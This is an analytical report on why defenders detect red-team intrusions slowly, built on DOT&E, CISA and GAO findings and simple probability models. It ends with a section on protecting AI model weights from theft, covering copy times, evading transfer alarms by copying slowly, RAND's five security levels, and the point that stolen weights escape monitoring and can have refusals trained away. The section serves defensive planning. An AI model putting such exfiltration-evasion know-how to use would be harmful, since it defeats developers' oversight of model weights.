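Looking for unusual behaviour takes more staff time than matching signatures, because most unusual behaviour is innocent. If a sensor wrongly flags 0.1% of accounts each day, defenders of a headquarters network with 300 accounts would get a false alarm about every three days. On a network with 800,000 accounts, roughly the number of users on the Air Force's main network, they would get 800 a day. If each took half an hour to investigate, the work would occupy about 50 people for eight hours a day.

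DOT&E uses the term "span of control" for how much of a network its defenders can cover. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E reported that the small networks with successful defences typically had at least one defender for every few hundred user accounts. A network of 800,000 accounts would need about 2,700 defenders at one per 300 accounts, or 1,600 at one per 500. DOT&E did not say how many defenders the Air Force had.

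DOT&E gave these ratios only for networks where the defence worked, so they are not a tested minimum. Small networks also tend to have clearer boundaries and fewer outside connections than large ones, and their staff can more easily learn what normal activity looks like. A better test would add defenders to a large network and measure whether detection improved. DOT&E wrote that the concept of span of control still had to mature.

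DOT&E judged that automated tools could give defenders only limited help, and one expensive attempt, the Joint Regional Security Stacks, went badly. The stacks were room-sized sets of equipment intended to centralise network security in regional sites. The Army and Air Force began installing them without operational testing, although DOT&E reported that earlier tests had shown defenders could not use them effectively. DISA assessed the stacks in September 2017 and found problems with the technology, procedures and training. By fiscal 2019, according to DOT&E, multiple assessments had indicated that the stacks did not help defend against realistic threats.

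Defenders also need to know a network well to recognise what is abnormal on it. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E observed that military staff on short rotations often had no chance to learn a network this well, or left the department once they had. Civilian employees and contractors who stayed longer could learn a network's normal patterns. DOT&E described some of the more capable defenders as "skilled hobbyists" who built their own detection tools and used them routinely.

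Two years later, DOT&E named a shortage of cyber expertise as the root cause of slow detection, poor reactions and several other failures. The public chapter does not compare well-staffed commands with poorly staffed ones to support this broad judgement.

Short-staffed defenders can concentrate on the devices and data that critical missions depend on, which the military calls "cyber key terrain". In fiscal 2017, DOT&E reported cases in which this prevented red teams from degrading a mission, but a red team may go unnoticed in the parts of the network that receive less attention.

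### Warnings that did not reach the right people

DOT&E wrote in its chapter on fiscal 2016 that the many bodies responsible for cyber defence often coordinated inefficiently or ineffectively, and that this contributed to missed opportunities to detect red teams. It gave no count or example, but in CISA's five-month test of a civilian agency, administrators investigated the red team's activity for weeks without the security centre knowing.

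Poor coordination can hide an intruder even when every group does its own job well, because each may have evidence that is too weak to act on alone. Suppose that the odds of an intruder being active on a given day are 1 to 1,000. A local analyst sees a login at a strange hour, the regional centre sees an unusual outgoing connection, and the help desk hears about a locked account. Each event is ten times as likely on a day with an intruder as on a day without one. Someone who knows about only one of them should put the odds at 1 to 100. If the events are independent, someone who knows about all three gets

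(1 / 1,000) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1

which means that an intruder is as likely as not. That would easily justify a search.

At some locations, sensors sent their data only to regional or higher-level centres, so the people who knew the network best could not see the data. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2017 that local defenders tended to succeed when they had direct access to sensor feeds. Cyber Protection Teams said they could anticipate unusual activity better when they could see data from more of the sensors. Organisations that responded well to red teams often departed from the department's formal division of work between tiers.

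These observations rest on an informal comparison between commands. Commands that gave local staff direct access to the data may also have had more skilled staff. But lack of access is still a plausible explanation, since analysts cannot recognise an intrusion from evidence that only another office receives.

Defenders also handled some of the warnings they received slowly or inaccurately. In fiscal 2018, DOT&E recommended a central, standard reporting process, with specific duties for local defenders, help desks and system managers. It added that a single model for all organisations did not work well.

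### Responses that came too late or did harm

DOT&E found that in fiscal 2014, even defenders who responded to an intrusion often acted too slowly to stop an intermediate or advanced opponent from moving to another foothold or gaining more privileges.

DOT&E described a fiscal 2015 exercise in which defenders identified an intrusion, worked together, and shut down the access point the red team had been using. But the red team had already moved to another foothold.

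A simple model shows how much speed matters. If a red team gains new footholds at random times, on average once every m hours, the chance that it has gained none by the time defenders close the first one is

P(no new foothold) = e^(−t/m)

where t is the number of hours that the defenders take after the red team gets in. If m is 12 hours, defenders who take 24 hours have a 14% chance of closing the first foothold before the red team gains another. Defenders who take six hours have a 61% chance. The numbers are invented, since DOT&E's public chapters describe response times only in words.

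Once a red team has several footholds, defenders also need to find them all. If there are five footholds and defenders have an independent 80% chance of finding each one, they will find all five only 33% of the time (0.8^5).

Some responses made matters worse. According to DOT&E, some defenders in fiscal 2014 rebooted machines that they believed a red team had compromised, or reloaded the software. Depending on the stage of the exercise, this cut users off from mission-critical services. Reloading could also remove patches installed earlier, which left the machine easier to attack. A reboot can erase evidence held in the computer's memory, and it doesn't necessarily remove the intruder, because an intruder with a valid password can log in again.

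DOT&E attributed many of that year's problems to procedures that commands had not fully developed or rehearsed. Several commands had begun to write playbooks for responding to particular attacks, and DOT&E sponsored drills for practising them. In fiscal 2015, DOT&E was also looking into contradictory or incomplete official instructions on how to raise a network's alert level when defenders detected or expected an attack.

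Defenders may also lose time waiting for permission. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E wrote that local staff could respond faster if they had authority to take selected actions with little outside coordination. But the same authority would allow them to reboot a machine the mission needs. Rehearsed playbooks could reduce that risk by settling in advance which systems local staff may disconnect.

Some responses succeeded, such as the one that began when an operator reported an altered display. But the public record is too vague to calculate a containment rate. DOT&E reported late responses in "many cases" in fiscal 2014, and rapid detection with an effective response in "very few instances" in fiscal 2019. It did not give the number of intrusions or detections in either case.

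### Cyber Protection Teams

A command that lacks enough defenders can ask for a Cyber Protection Team, but the quality of these teams' help varied. Cyber Command created the teams before it and the services had mature plans to train and equip them. In its chapter on fiscal 2016, DOT&E reported that many of the 68 teams still lacked the training or equipment to provide effective and timely support. Some of the original members arrived without the necessary skills, and many current members were due to leave within a year.

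It often took a long time to get a team to a network, and some teams had further problems after they arrived. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E reported that some were understaffed and had members with little operational experience of their tools. Others did not know the network well enough to join the local defenders quickly, and some spent too much time on local administrative requirements. A team that loses three days this way loses 21% of a two-week exercise or 43% of a one-week exercise.

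Defensive teams did better when they worked with people who already knew the network. In fiscal 2015, a local hunt team supported by a Cyber Protection Team found a red team by reviewing logs, and DOT&E later saw similar successes. The extra staff allowed defenders to review alerts and logs sooner, according to DOT&E's chapter on fiscal 2017.

US Africa Command tried to remove the delay by setting up a separate connection between its headquarters network and its assigned protection teams at Fort Gordon, Georgia, so that the teams could work on the network continuously. DOT&E reported that the teams knew the network better and gave better support as a result, but it did not say whether they detected more intrusions.

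DOT&E held its course for protection teams in April and May 2015, then ran an experiment in July and August comparing teams that had trained together with teams that had not. DOT&E reported that early results indicated the trained teams performed "significantly better".

This is closer to a controlled experiment than most of DOT&E's evidence on defenders, but the published account omits the number of teams, their scores and how DOT&E decided which teams received training. The experiment probably took place on a practice range, where teams would not face all the obstacles that delayed them in real deployments. It supports the claim that practicing as a team makes defenders better, but it does not show how much better they would do on a command's live network.

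### Turbo Challenge 2014 and other successes

In Turbo Challenge 2014, US Transportation Command quickly detected an opponent of intermediate skill and kept it from affecting the command's missions. DOT&E credited skilled local defenders, as well as users and administrators who took security seriously.

| Practice at Transportation Command | How it probably helped |
|---|---|
| Enforced rules for strong passwords and safe password storage | Made it harder to spread through the network with stolen credentials |
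| Hardened the servers that faced the internet | Closed a common way in |
| Reviewed network logs consistently, using automated scripts | Brought suspicious entries to light without anyone having to read every line |
| Had effective processes for incident response and reporting | Got warnings to people who could act on them in time |

The first two practices match two of the red teams' main methods that year, attacking vulnerable web services and using stolen credentials. A red team that cannot easily reuse passwords has to move more slowly or try something more noticeable, and either would give the people reviewing the logs a better chance of detecting it.

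The practices were ordinary, and DOT&E recommended all four to the other commands and the services. One exercise does not show that they are enough, however. DOT&E did not say how quickly the defenders noticed the red team, how far it had got, which of the practices made the difference, or how many commands followed the same practices and still failed. DOT&E assessed Turbo Challenge again in fiscal 2015 but did not publish a separate result, so it is not publicly known whether the command repeated its success.

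The same chapter describes other defences that worked in fiscal 2015. Prompt software updates removed weaknesses that red teams routinely found elsewhere. Whitelisting stopped a red team from expanding its foothold, although DOT&E was also investigating problems with the effectiveness of whitelisting products such as AppLocker and Bit9. Layered defences against phishing and other common attack methods forced red teams to take more time and use more advanced techniques. The hunt team's log review was the only detection among the successes DOT&E listed, while the others made the red team's work harder.

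That kind of success depends on the attacker's skill. In one exercise that year, network defences blocked a persistent red team whose publicly known exploits no longer worked. DOT&E's pool of advanced operators then supplied techniques from two developers, which let the team get through. DOT&E considered this fair because intelligence analysts believed the adversary the team was playing had more advanced tools.

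In fiscal 2017, DOT&E reported that commands did better against red teams when their leaders made cybersecurity a priority and when they had set up a joint cyber centre. Successful defenders also used intelligence about an attacker's likely aims to decide which parts of the network to watch most closely. A year later, DOT&E wrote that a "common thread" in successful defences was a knowledgeable cyber operator with adequate technology and tools.

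DOT&E's public chapters list what successful defences had in common, but not how often unsuccessful ones had the same features, so the lists can't establish what caused the success. If nine out of ten successful commands had a knowledgeable operator, but so did eight out of ten unsuccessful ones, the operator's presence would explain very little. A classified DOT&E report from fiscal 2018 may contain better evidence, because it examined how defences had performed against observed attacks and identified specific changes that had proven to help.

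### Which causes persisted after 2020

The chapters on fiscal 2021 to 2023 show that most of these weaknesses remained, although defences had improved in places. The table lists the later findings next to the kind of evidence that first supported each explanation.

| Explanation | Basis before 2020 | Findings for fiscal 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders used native tools and stolen credentials | Comparison of detection rates, without published figures | Movement inside a network was still hard to detect (2021); multifactor authentication and control of privileged accounts had shortfalls (2022) |
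| Defenders were too few or lacked experience | Informal comparison of small and large networks; DOT&E's judgement on experience | Many critical missions lacked capable defenders (2022); local defenders with more resources and training tended to be more capable (2023) |
| Defence organisations coordinated poorly | DOT&E's judgement | Lower tiers did not know about failures above them (2022); information sharing needed improvement at all levels (2023) |
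| Defenders responded slowly or badly | Observed cases; DOT&E's judgement on why | Lack of realistic training left defenders unable to respond quickly (2021); several commands responded faster (2023) |

In fiscal 2022, DOT&E reported a different coordination problem from the one it had described six years earlier: technologies and defences at higher levels had failed, and the lower-level organisations that fully depended on them did not know. Local staff may then leave a gap unguarded because they believe someone else is covering it. CISA found the same kind of mistake at the agency that left its parent organisation to monitor outgoing domain-name lookups.

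To solve this problem, local defenders would need to know whether the protection above them was working. Faster sharing of incident reports would not help, because no one has an incident to report. DOT&E called for automatic ways to monitor the state of a mission network's cyber defences, which suggests that such monitoring was not yet common. In its chapter on fiscal 2023, DOT&E still urged organisations to make sure they could reliably report incidents and share threat intelligence.

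DOT&E increasingly emphasised people over equipment, and in fiscal 2021 it argued that the department should shift its main focus from technology to the staff who defend networks. It said that without realistic training, these staff would be unable to detect attacks quickly or respond effectively. A year earlier, DOT&E had reported better results from commands that trained routinely under cyberattack, which gives this argument some support. But commands that choose to train this way may already care more about cyber defence, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

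Sensing showed signs of progress in fiscal 2021. DOT&E tested Microsoft's endpoint security software for the Navy, and the positive results contributed to a decision to use it on all Navy endpoints. Its analysts also used machine learning to examine very large sets of the department's network traffic and found previously undetected problems. DOT&E did not say whether any were intrusions.

A year later, DOT&E noted many efforts across the department to log and analyse every action on its networks, but said their effectiveness was still unclear.

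## How exercise conditions distort the results

An exercise differs from a real attack in who attacks, how long they have, what they may do and who is on watch. Each difference can raise or lower the detection rate. If an exercise makes intruders easier to catch, a missed intrusion is more worrying and a detection is less reassuring.

| Condition | How it makes defenders look | What is publicly known about its size |
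|---|---|---|
| Red teams are less capable than a state attacker | Better | DOT&E describes the gap in skill, but not its effect on detection |
| Defenders expect a red team | Better | Unknown |
| The exercise lasts days instead of months | Better or worse, depending on the measure | Typical lengths, but not the effect |
| Regional defenders do not take part | Worse | They joined half of the fiscal 2014 exercises; the effect is unknown |
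| The red team receives access or inside information | Worse at keeping intruders out; unclear for detection | Unknown |
| Staff mistake an attack for part of the exercise | Worse | Unknown |
| The rules forbid disruptive attacks | Worse at detection; recovery goes untested | Unknown |

### Red teams weaker than a state attacker

In its chapter on fiscal 2019, DOT&E wrote that most of its red teams worked at a moderate level or below, and that none could routinely operate like an advanced nation-state. Several of the eight teams it listed as certified by the National Security Agency had lost so much skill, for lack of expertise and resources, that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively. In most of the 60 or more weapon tests that DOT&E monitored that year, the simulated threat was also far more limited than an advanced adversary would be.

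The best red teams had too much work. DOT&E reported that many of the most skilled operators left in fiscal 2018 for commercial jobs that paid more or required less travel. Red teams lacked the time and money to develop new tools, and in several cases no team was available for an assessment.

In fiscal 2021, DOT&E compared its red teams' capabilities with intelligence reports on advanced attackers. The most frequent gaps were too little time on the network, limited tools, weak techniques, unrealistic ground rules and no plan for a whole campaign. DOT&E contrasted the red teams with the SolarWinds attackers, who erased signs of their presence in commercial networks and kept their access for months.

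A less skilled red team is usually easier to detect. Defenders who miss a moderately skilled team would probably miss a better one too, and may still miss a state attacker even if they catch that team. To show how much skill affects detection, DOT&E would have to publish detection rates for teams of different skill against the same defenders. The closest public evidence is its finding that defenders caught red teams much more often when the teams could not use native tools.

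The loss of skilled operators could also explain why detection improved between fiscal 2014 and 2017, since defenders could have caught weaker red teams more often without getting any better themselves. IDA's analysis accounted for how often red teams used passwords and foreign tools, but not for how skilfully they used them. This explanation is uncertain, however, because DOT&E reported the worst losses in fiscal 2018 and 2019, after detection had improved.

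### Defenders who expect an attack

Staff in a combatant command exercise have good reason to expect a red team. DOT&E wrote in fiscal 2021 that every exercise it took part in included one, and some commands rehearse attacks beforehand.

Expecting an attack changes how an analyst reads an alert. As a hypothetical example, suppose an alert is 100 times as likely when an intruder is active as when none is. On an ordinary day, when the odds of an active intruder are 1 to 1,000, the alert raises them to 1 to 10, or about 9%. During an exercise, the analyst may think the red team is as likely to be active as not, and the same alert then raises the odds to 100 to 1, or about 99%. An analyst could therefore reasonably ignore an alert on an ordinary day and act on the same alert during an exercise.

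An exercise may plausibly also make staff less suspicious. It brings visitors, temporary accounts and simulated failures, so someone who sees a strange login may assume that the organisers caused it. In the best-documented misreading, however, the operators in GAO's report mistook an attack for a crash simply because their system crashed so often.

A red team could measure both effects by attacking the same command with and without notice. CISA's unannounced test of a civilian agency comes closest to the attack without notice, but its defenders, network and red team all differed from those in a military exercise.

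### Five days or five months

Some exercises last only five days. DOT&E said in fiscal 2017 that this was barely enough time for a command to confirm that it could carry out its basic missions, even without a cyberattack. It also leaves a red team little time to explore the network before it has to act.

A hurried red team is easier to notice, but defenders also have fewer days to notice it. Suppose that each day defenders have a 10% chance of detecting a hurried team and a 1% chance of detecting a patient one, independent of other days.

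| Intruder | Detected within 5 days | Detected within 150 days |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried, 10% a day | 41% | Nearly 100% |
| Patient, 1% a day | 5% | 78% |

In a five-day exercise against the hurried team, defenders would catch 41% of intrusions. That figure far overestimates the share of patient intruders they would catch in the first five days and underestimates the share they would catch eventually. How useful the late detections are, if at all, depends on what the intruder has done by then.

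The 78% figure also depends on the chance of detection staying constant, which is doubtful. An intruder who has found a blind spot can stay in it, and old logs may disappear. In CISA's test, the agency's security centre did not find the red team in five months.

### Missing defenders and inside help

DOT&E assessed half of the fiscal 2014 exercises without a regional centre, which probably made the department's defences look worse than they were. For example, if local staff had a 20% chance of detecting an intrusion and a regional centre had an independent 30% chance, together they would detect 44%. Without the regional centre, the detection rate would be 20%, and a year in which it joined half of the exercises would average 32%.

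These figures are invented, and the real effect could be much smaller if both groups watch the same sensors. A test with only local staff also wouldn't distort the results for networks that have no regional centre to call on, which included most networks shared with allies in fiscal 2019.

Inside help for the red team is harder to classify. As in the weapon tests, it makes a system look easier to enter than it is. Starting with a working account would also make defenders look worse at detection, because the red team skips phishing and other early steps that they might have noticed. But starting inside may be a fair substitute for the months a real attacker could spend getting in.

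Defenders sometimes receive help too. In one case, an official notice from CISA prompted an infrastructure operator to start hunting for an intruder. The operator would probably have taken longer to detect the intruder without the notice.

### Attacks that the rules forbid

In fiscal 2014, exercise authorities allowed red teams to do more on live networks than in earlier years, but still mostly limited them to gaining access and stealing information. In several exercises, they also allowed some denial of service or changes to data. DOT&E understood the need to protect working networks, but warned that operators and defenders were missing the chance to detect and respond to realistic attacks.

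Banning disruption in an exercise can lower the detection rate, because disruption is often the most visible part of an attack. In fiscal 2015, an operator detected a red team by noticing an altered display. If the rules had forbidden that alteration, the operator would have had nothing to notice. However, the detections lost to such a ban are mainly those that come after the damage has begun.

Barring red teams from causing major effects also prevents units from showing that they can recover. DOT&E observed very few recoveries in fiscal 2019, partly because most exercises and tests had this restriction. The low count is therefore weak evidence that units cannot recover. Their ability to recover was largely untested, as DOT&E had by then been reporting for more than a decade.

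DOT&E wrote in fiscal 2021 that exercise authorities still seldom permitted realistic cyber effects because such effects could interfere with other training objectives. It warned that this gave troops and leaders "a false sense of confidence".

A ban on disruption matters much less for espionage, because a real spy would have no wish to crash the network either.

### What persistent operations correct

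Persistent cyber operations mainly correct for the limited time red teams have in exercises. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E reported that red teams with longer to plan and attack often found more vulnerabilities and better understood what these meant for military operations. Defenders also have no exercise date to prepare for, and a long operation can show that they took several months to detect the red team.

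But the operations draw on the same overworked red teams. When the first standing ground rules took effect in fiscal 2014, DOT&E expected growing demand for cyber experts to outweigh any labour savings. In fiscal 2019 it was working to add four persistent operations the following year, but there were still six in fiscal 2021, when it called them "part-time".

If a red team works part-time, the length of its access can overstate how long it was active. A team that is active one week in four works for about six and a half weeks over six months. If nobody detects it, it has had six months of undetected access, but defenders had little or no new activity to notice for most of that time.

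Persistent red teams also change the networks they test. Repairs made after their reports improve security, but later results then come from a network that is better defended than most. Any ban on disruption still applies, however long a team stays.

Six operations a year are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Even if all six were independent and went undetected, the true rate could be as high as 39%.

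### A selective public record

Most of the military figures that would settle these questions are classified. DOT&E published two classified reports in 2017, one of which used a new method to evaluate how well a network supports its defenders. This secrecy is reasonable, since an adversary could use a list of detection rates by command to choose where to attack. But it prevents outsiders from checking whether the changes DOT&E describes publicly are large or small.

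Secrecy does not bias the public record in an obvious direction, because it hides successes as well as failures. The choice of which cases to publish is more likely to do so. CISA writes its advisories to teach other organisations, and a test that exposed many weaknesses has more to teach. Inspectors general look for deficiencies. If failures were three times as likely to appear in public as successes, a true detection rate of 50% would look like 25%:

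0.5 / (0.5 + 3 × 0.5) = 25%

Selection can also favour successes. DOT&E named Transportation Command when it praised the defence in Turbo Challenge 2014, but did not name the commands whose defences it described as poor in the same chapter. Infrastructure operators that volunteer for a CISA test may be better prepared than those that don't.

Some networks are missing from the results. In fiscal 2014, Africa Command's exercise Epic Guardian was cancelled and became a site visit, and DOT&E had no opportunity to assess European Command or the Air Force. In fiscal 2021, the department's contracts with commercial cloud companies did not allow it to test their infrastructure independently, even though it stored highly sensitive data there. Several contractors had offered joint assessments with their own red teams, which DOT&E welcomed but did not consider equivalent to an independent test. DOT&E's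 fiscal 2025 report still lists networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testing among the limitations it found.

These gaps make it risky to apply one network's rate to another. A headquarters with a few hundred users, a commercial cloud and a weapon with no outside connection need different defences. An average across them would depend mostly on which kind the testers assessed most often.

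### The 2025 cuts to the testing bodies

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink by more than half. According to DefenseScoop, the office had 82 civilian and 12 military staff, and the order left it 30 civilian and 15 military posts, a 63% cut in civilian staff. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives the starting point as 126 authorised civilian posts, which makes the cut 76%. Both figures could be correct if many of the authorised posts were vacant.

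The order also ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth said the changes would save $300 million a year and that some of the office's work was redundant or nonessential, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

DOT&E also cut the list of programmes it oversees, but the published totals conflict. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the advocacy group POGO, reports a fall from 251 programmes to 152. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), citing GAO, says the list had 173 programmes in May 2025 and DOT&E then removed 90, which would leave 83. But DOT&E counted 173 at the end of September 2025. Breaking Defense may have given the total after the removals as the total before them. Some removals did not reduce oversight, because the programmes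 had ended or merged.

The gap is clearer for weapons on the middle-tier pathway, where DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 active efforts (14%) in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E staff warned that the services could use this and similar pathways to avoid legally required operational tests. If a programme skips such a test, there may be no red team for its defenders to detect.

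The exercise assessments survived the cuts, at least at first. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E includes a chapter on the Cyber Assessment Program and writes that the programme continues to work with Cyber Command. That year DOT&E also completed a review of the department's red teams that Congress had requested. But the cuts came only four months before the fiscal year ended, so fiscal 2025 is too early to show their full effect.

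Comparisons between years may also become harder, because they need consistent records. In its June 2026 letter to Congress, GAO asked whether the department should have its own store of digital test data, because DOT&E relies on one that IDA manages under contract. IDA also did the public analysis of whether detection had improved. If the department lost access to the old records, nobody could repeat that analysis with newer exercises.

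The supply of red teams may be shrinking too. HigherGov's *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a commercial summary of budget documents, says the fiscal 2026 budget ends funding for an Army acquisition red team that had supported persistent operations at combatant commands. This is a second-hand account. Other teams could take over the work, but they were already short of staff.

Cuts to red teams would affect the civilian record even more, because a few CISA advisories and inspector general reports supply nearly all of its detail. Losing one team could remove a large share of the new evidence.

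### Questions to ask about a detection rate

- Does the rate count actions, intrusions or exercises, and did a person have to recognise the intruder?
- How skilled was the red team, and could it use native tools and stolen passwords?
- Did the defenders know that an attack was coming, or receive a hint once it had begun?
- When did the clock start, how long was the red team active, and how did the analysts treat intrusions that nobody had found by the end?
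- Which defenders took part, and would the same people be watching in an ordinary week?
- What access did the red team receive, and which attacks and networks were off-limits?
- Who chose the network, had red teams tested it before, and who decided to publish the result?

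## What detection must achieve when the asset can be copied

DOT&E's assessors judge a defence largely by whether a command can continue its mission under attack and how quickly it restores what it has lost. The military usually calls this "fighting through" an attack. This aim makes sense when the attacker wants to disrupt something, because restoring the system undoes most of the damage.

The same aim does not fit theft. The owner of a stolen file usually still has it, and the owner's service may never have stopped, so there is nothing to restore. The intruder also keeps the copy after defenders remove them from the network.

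An AI model's weights, the trained numerical parameters that let anyone with a copy run it, are a clear example. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 1,000 tokens (word fragments).

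A thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND study's first author said that a thief runs the model where the developer can't monitor it and can train away its refusals.

For weights, the useful measure is therefore the chance that defenders detect and stop the intruder before the copy is complete.

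### How long copying takes

The minimum copying time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, an intruder needs at least 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to copy it.

| Transfer speed | Whole model (1 terabyte) | Compressed copy (500 gigabytes) | One-tenth (100 gigabytes) |
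|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 46 days | 9.3 days |

The smaller sizes matter because an intruder may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform decently with four bits per parameter, which would halve this file. Many models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the network process each token. A thief might gain dangerous capabilities from as little as a quarter of such a model's weights. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size. For this model that is 100 gigabytes, the amount that testers downloaded from a weapon system in one of GAO's cases.

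### The chance of stopping a copy in time

Let W be the time from the intruder's first access to the completed copy, and r the delay between noticing the intruder and stopping the transfer. Defenders have to notice the intruder by time W − r. If they detect intruders at a constant rate λ, which is one divided by the mean time to detect, the chance of stopping the copy is

P(stop) = 1 − e^(−λ(W − r)) when W is greater than r

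and zero otherwise.

Suppose defenders take 23 days on average to detect an intruder, the illustrative mean from the invented ten-day test, and the intruder starts copying at once. With that same detection ability, their chance of stopping the copy depends on how long it takes and how quickly they respond. If the copy takes 22 hours and they respond without delay, they stop it about 4% of the time. If the copy takes 93 days and they need a day to respond, they stop it about 98% of the time.

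The response delay can matter more than the sensors. Defenders who need a day to cut off a transfer will not stop a 22-hour copy, even if they notice it in the first minute. At 1 gigabit per second, each hour of delay lets out another 450 gigabytes. At 1 megabit per second, it lets out 450 megabytes, so defenders have time to investigate an alert before they disconnect anything.

A developer can also turn the formula round and ask how quickly its defenders must detect intruders. To stop a share P of copies, the mean time to detect can be no longer than

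m = (W − r) / −ln(1 − P)

The table applies this to a target of 95%, with one hour to respond.

| Time from first access to completed copy | Longest acceptable mean time to detect |
|---|---|
| 2.2 hours | 24 minutes |
| 22 hours | 7 hours |
| 93 days | 31 days |

The Commerce Department took seven days to notice its inspectors' attacks, which would be far too late for a copy that took 22 hours.

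The 98% chance of stopping the slow copy depends heavily on how much data the intruder needs. If 100 gigabytes is enough, the copy takes 9.3 days instead of 93, and the chance falls to 30%.

The formula also assumes a constant detection rate, yet the CISA red team that an agency's security centre missed for five months could have finished a 93-day copy with almost two months to spare. If defenders can see only a share v of intrusions and are blind to the rest, the chance of stopping a copy becomes

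P(stop) = v × (1 − e^(−λ(W − r)))

With v at one half, the 93-day copy gives 49%, and slowing the transfer further can never raise the chance above 50%.

A developer that doesn't trust any estimate of λ could base its limit on outbound traffic on the longest intrusion it wants to withstand. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the intruders in the SolarWinds attack had an estimated 14 months of undetected access. For a terabyte to take longer than that to copy out, outbound traffic would have to stay below about 0.22 megabits per second. For 100 gigabytes, the limit would be about 0.022 megabits per second. Defenders would still have to detect the intruder within those 14 months.

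### Quiet transfers and the time before copying

A slow transfer may be harder to notice, which could cancel the benefit of the extra time it gives defenders. Suppose defenders detect a transfer at 100 megabits per second at a rate of 1 per day, and the rate falls in proportion to the speed, to 0.01 per day at 1 megabit per second. If they respond instantly, they stop 60% of copies at either speed, because the slow copy takes 100 times as long but is detected at one hundredth the rate.

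When the same defenders take a day to respond, they stop none of the fast copies but still stop 60% of the slow ones. Slower copying therefore gives defenders time to respond even when it doesn't make detection more likely.

An intruder does better by copying data slowly if this reduces the chance of detection proportionally more than the speed. This could happen if an alarm sounds only above some threshold, such as 10 megabits per second. An intruder who can choose the speed will pick one that avoids the alarm. After a first attempt failed, one of CISA's red teams got its mock data out by splitting it into smaller blocks.

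An enforced transfer limit prevents attackers from copying the asset quickly, but it doesn't reveal slow copying. Defenders could look for slow copying by comparing each day's total outbound data with what legitimate use can explain. A steady flow of 1 megabit per second looks small at any moment but adds up to 10.8 gigabytes a day.

Most intruders also need time to reach the weights, and defenders may notice them during that time. If the intruder spends time A gaining access and time T copying, and defenders detect the two activities at different rates, then

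P(stop) = 1 − e^(−(λ₁A + λ₂(T − r))) when T is greater than r

Here λ₁ is the detection rate before copying starts and λ₂ is the rate during the transfer. In one of CISA's infrastructure tests, the red team needed about two weeks to take over a domain controller. If a thief spent 14 days gaining access and 22 hours copying, defenders with a mean detection time of 23 days at both stages and a one-day response delay would stop 45% of thefts. They would stop none if they could detect the thief only during the copying, because it would finish before they could respond.

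Insiders may skip this stage. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example in which 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 98% chance of not stealing them. The chance that at least one steals them is 64% (1 − 0.98^50), if their decisions are independent. When an employee already has permission to read the weights, defenders have little to detect except the transfer.

### Five security levels for model weights

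RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and used their views to define five security levels. Each level is named for the attackers it should withstand. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at level 4 also does everything in levels 1 to 3. RAND offers them as rough benchmarks, not as a formal standard.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Monitoring | Testing |
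|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Logs of who accessed the weights and when | Internal review at least once a year |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Logs of all sensitive activity that nobody can edit; checks on every copy of the weights; responders on call at all hours | Outside review and penetration test; practice phishing |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Human review of sampled activity; automatic alerts for unusual traffic; honeypots, which are decoys such as fake weights | Elite outside red team with employee credentials and access to designs and code |
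| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Logs protected by hardware; an alert for any communication that doesn't match a known use | Repeated attempts to get data out; red team with experience of foreign intelligence services |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Several people review anything that leaves an isolated network | A dedicated team that searches for unknown software flaws |

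Several of these measures lengthen the copying time. At level 3, one option lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, as long as the server's total output stays very low. RAND suggests less than 1% of the weights' size per year and gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example. At that rate, copying a terabyte would take about 285 years.

Another example in the same passage is much looser. Each approved researcher gets 1 gigabyte of output a month, and there are perhaps 50 such accounts. An intruder would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes through one account, but only two months through all 50. At 600 gigabytes a year, the 50 accounts could release 60% of a one-terabyte model, so the total across all accounts matters more than the limit on each one.

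Level 4 closes this gap with a hardware limit on the combined traffic of all network connections, for example 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, transferring 100 gigabytes would take two years, longer than the SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed. Because the limit is in the hardware, an intruder who takes over the software can't simply switch it off.

At level 5, developers either build tamper-resistant hardware that cannot output the weights or keep the weights on an isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes a month in total may leave that network. This limit would still allow 100 gigabytes out in two months, so much of the protection has to come from the people who review each transfer.

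Some of the experts thought output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A site that sends customers 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, would send out 50 gigabytes in about two weeks, which is the whole year's allowance at level 4 for a one-terabyte model. A public service may therefore need a higher limit or a more selective one, such as a device that lets through only readable text.

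Honeypots were also controversial, and many of the experts believed they do not work. A honeypot could still be valuable if it catches an intruder during the access stage, before any of the real weights are taken. Its value depends on whether a careful intruder would touch it, which a red team could test.

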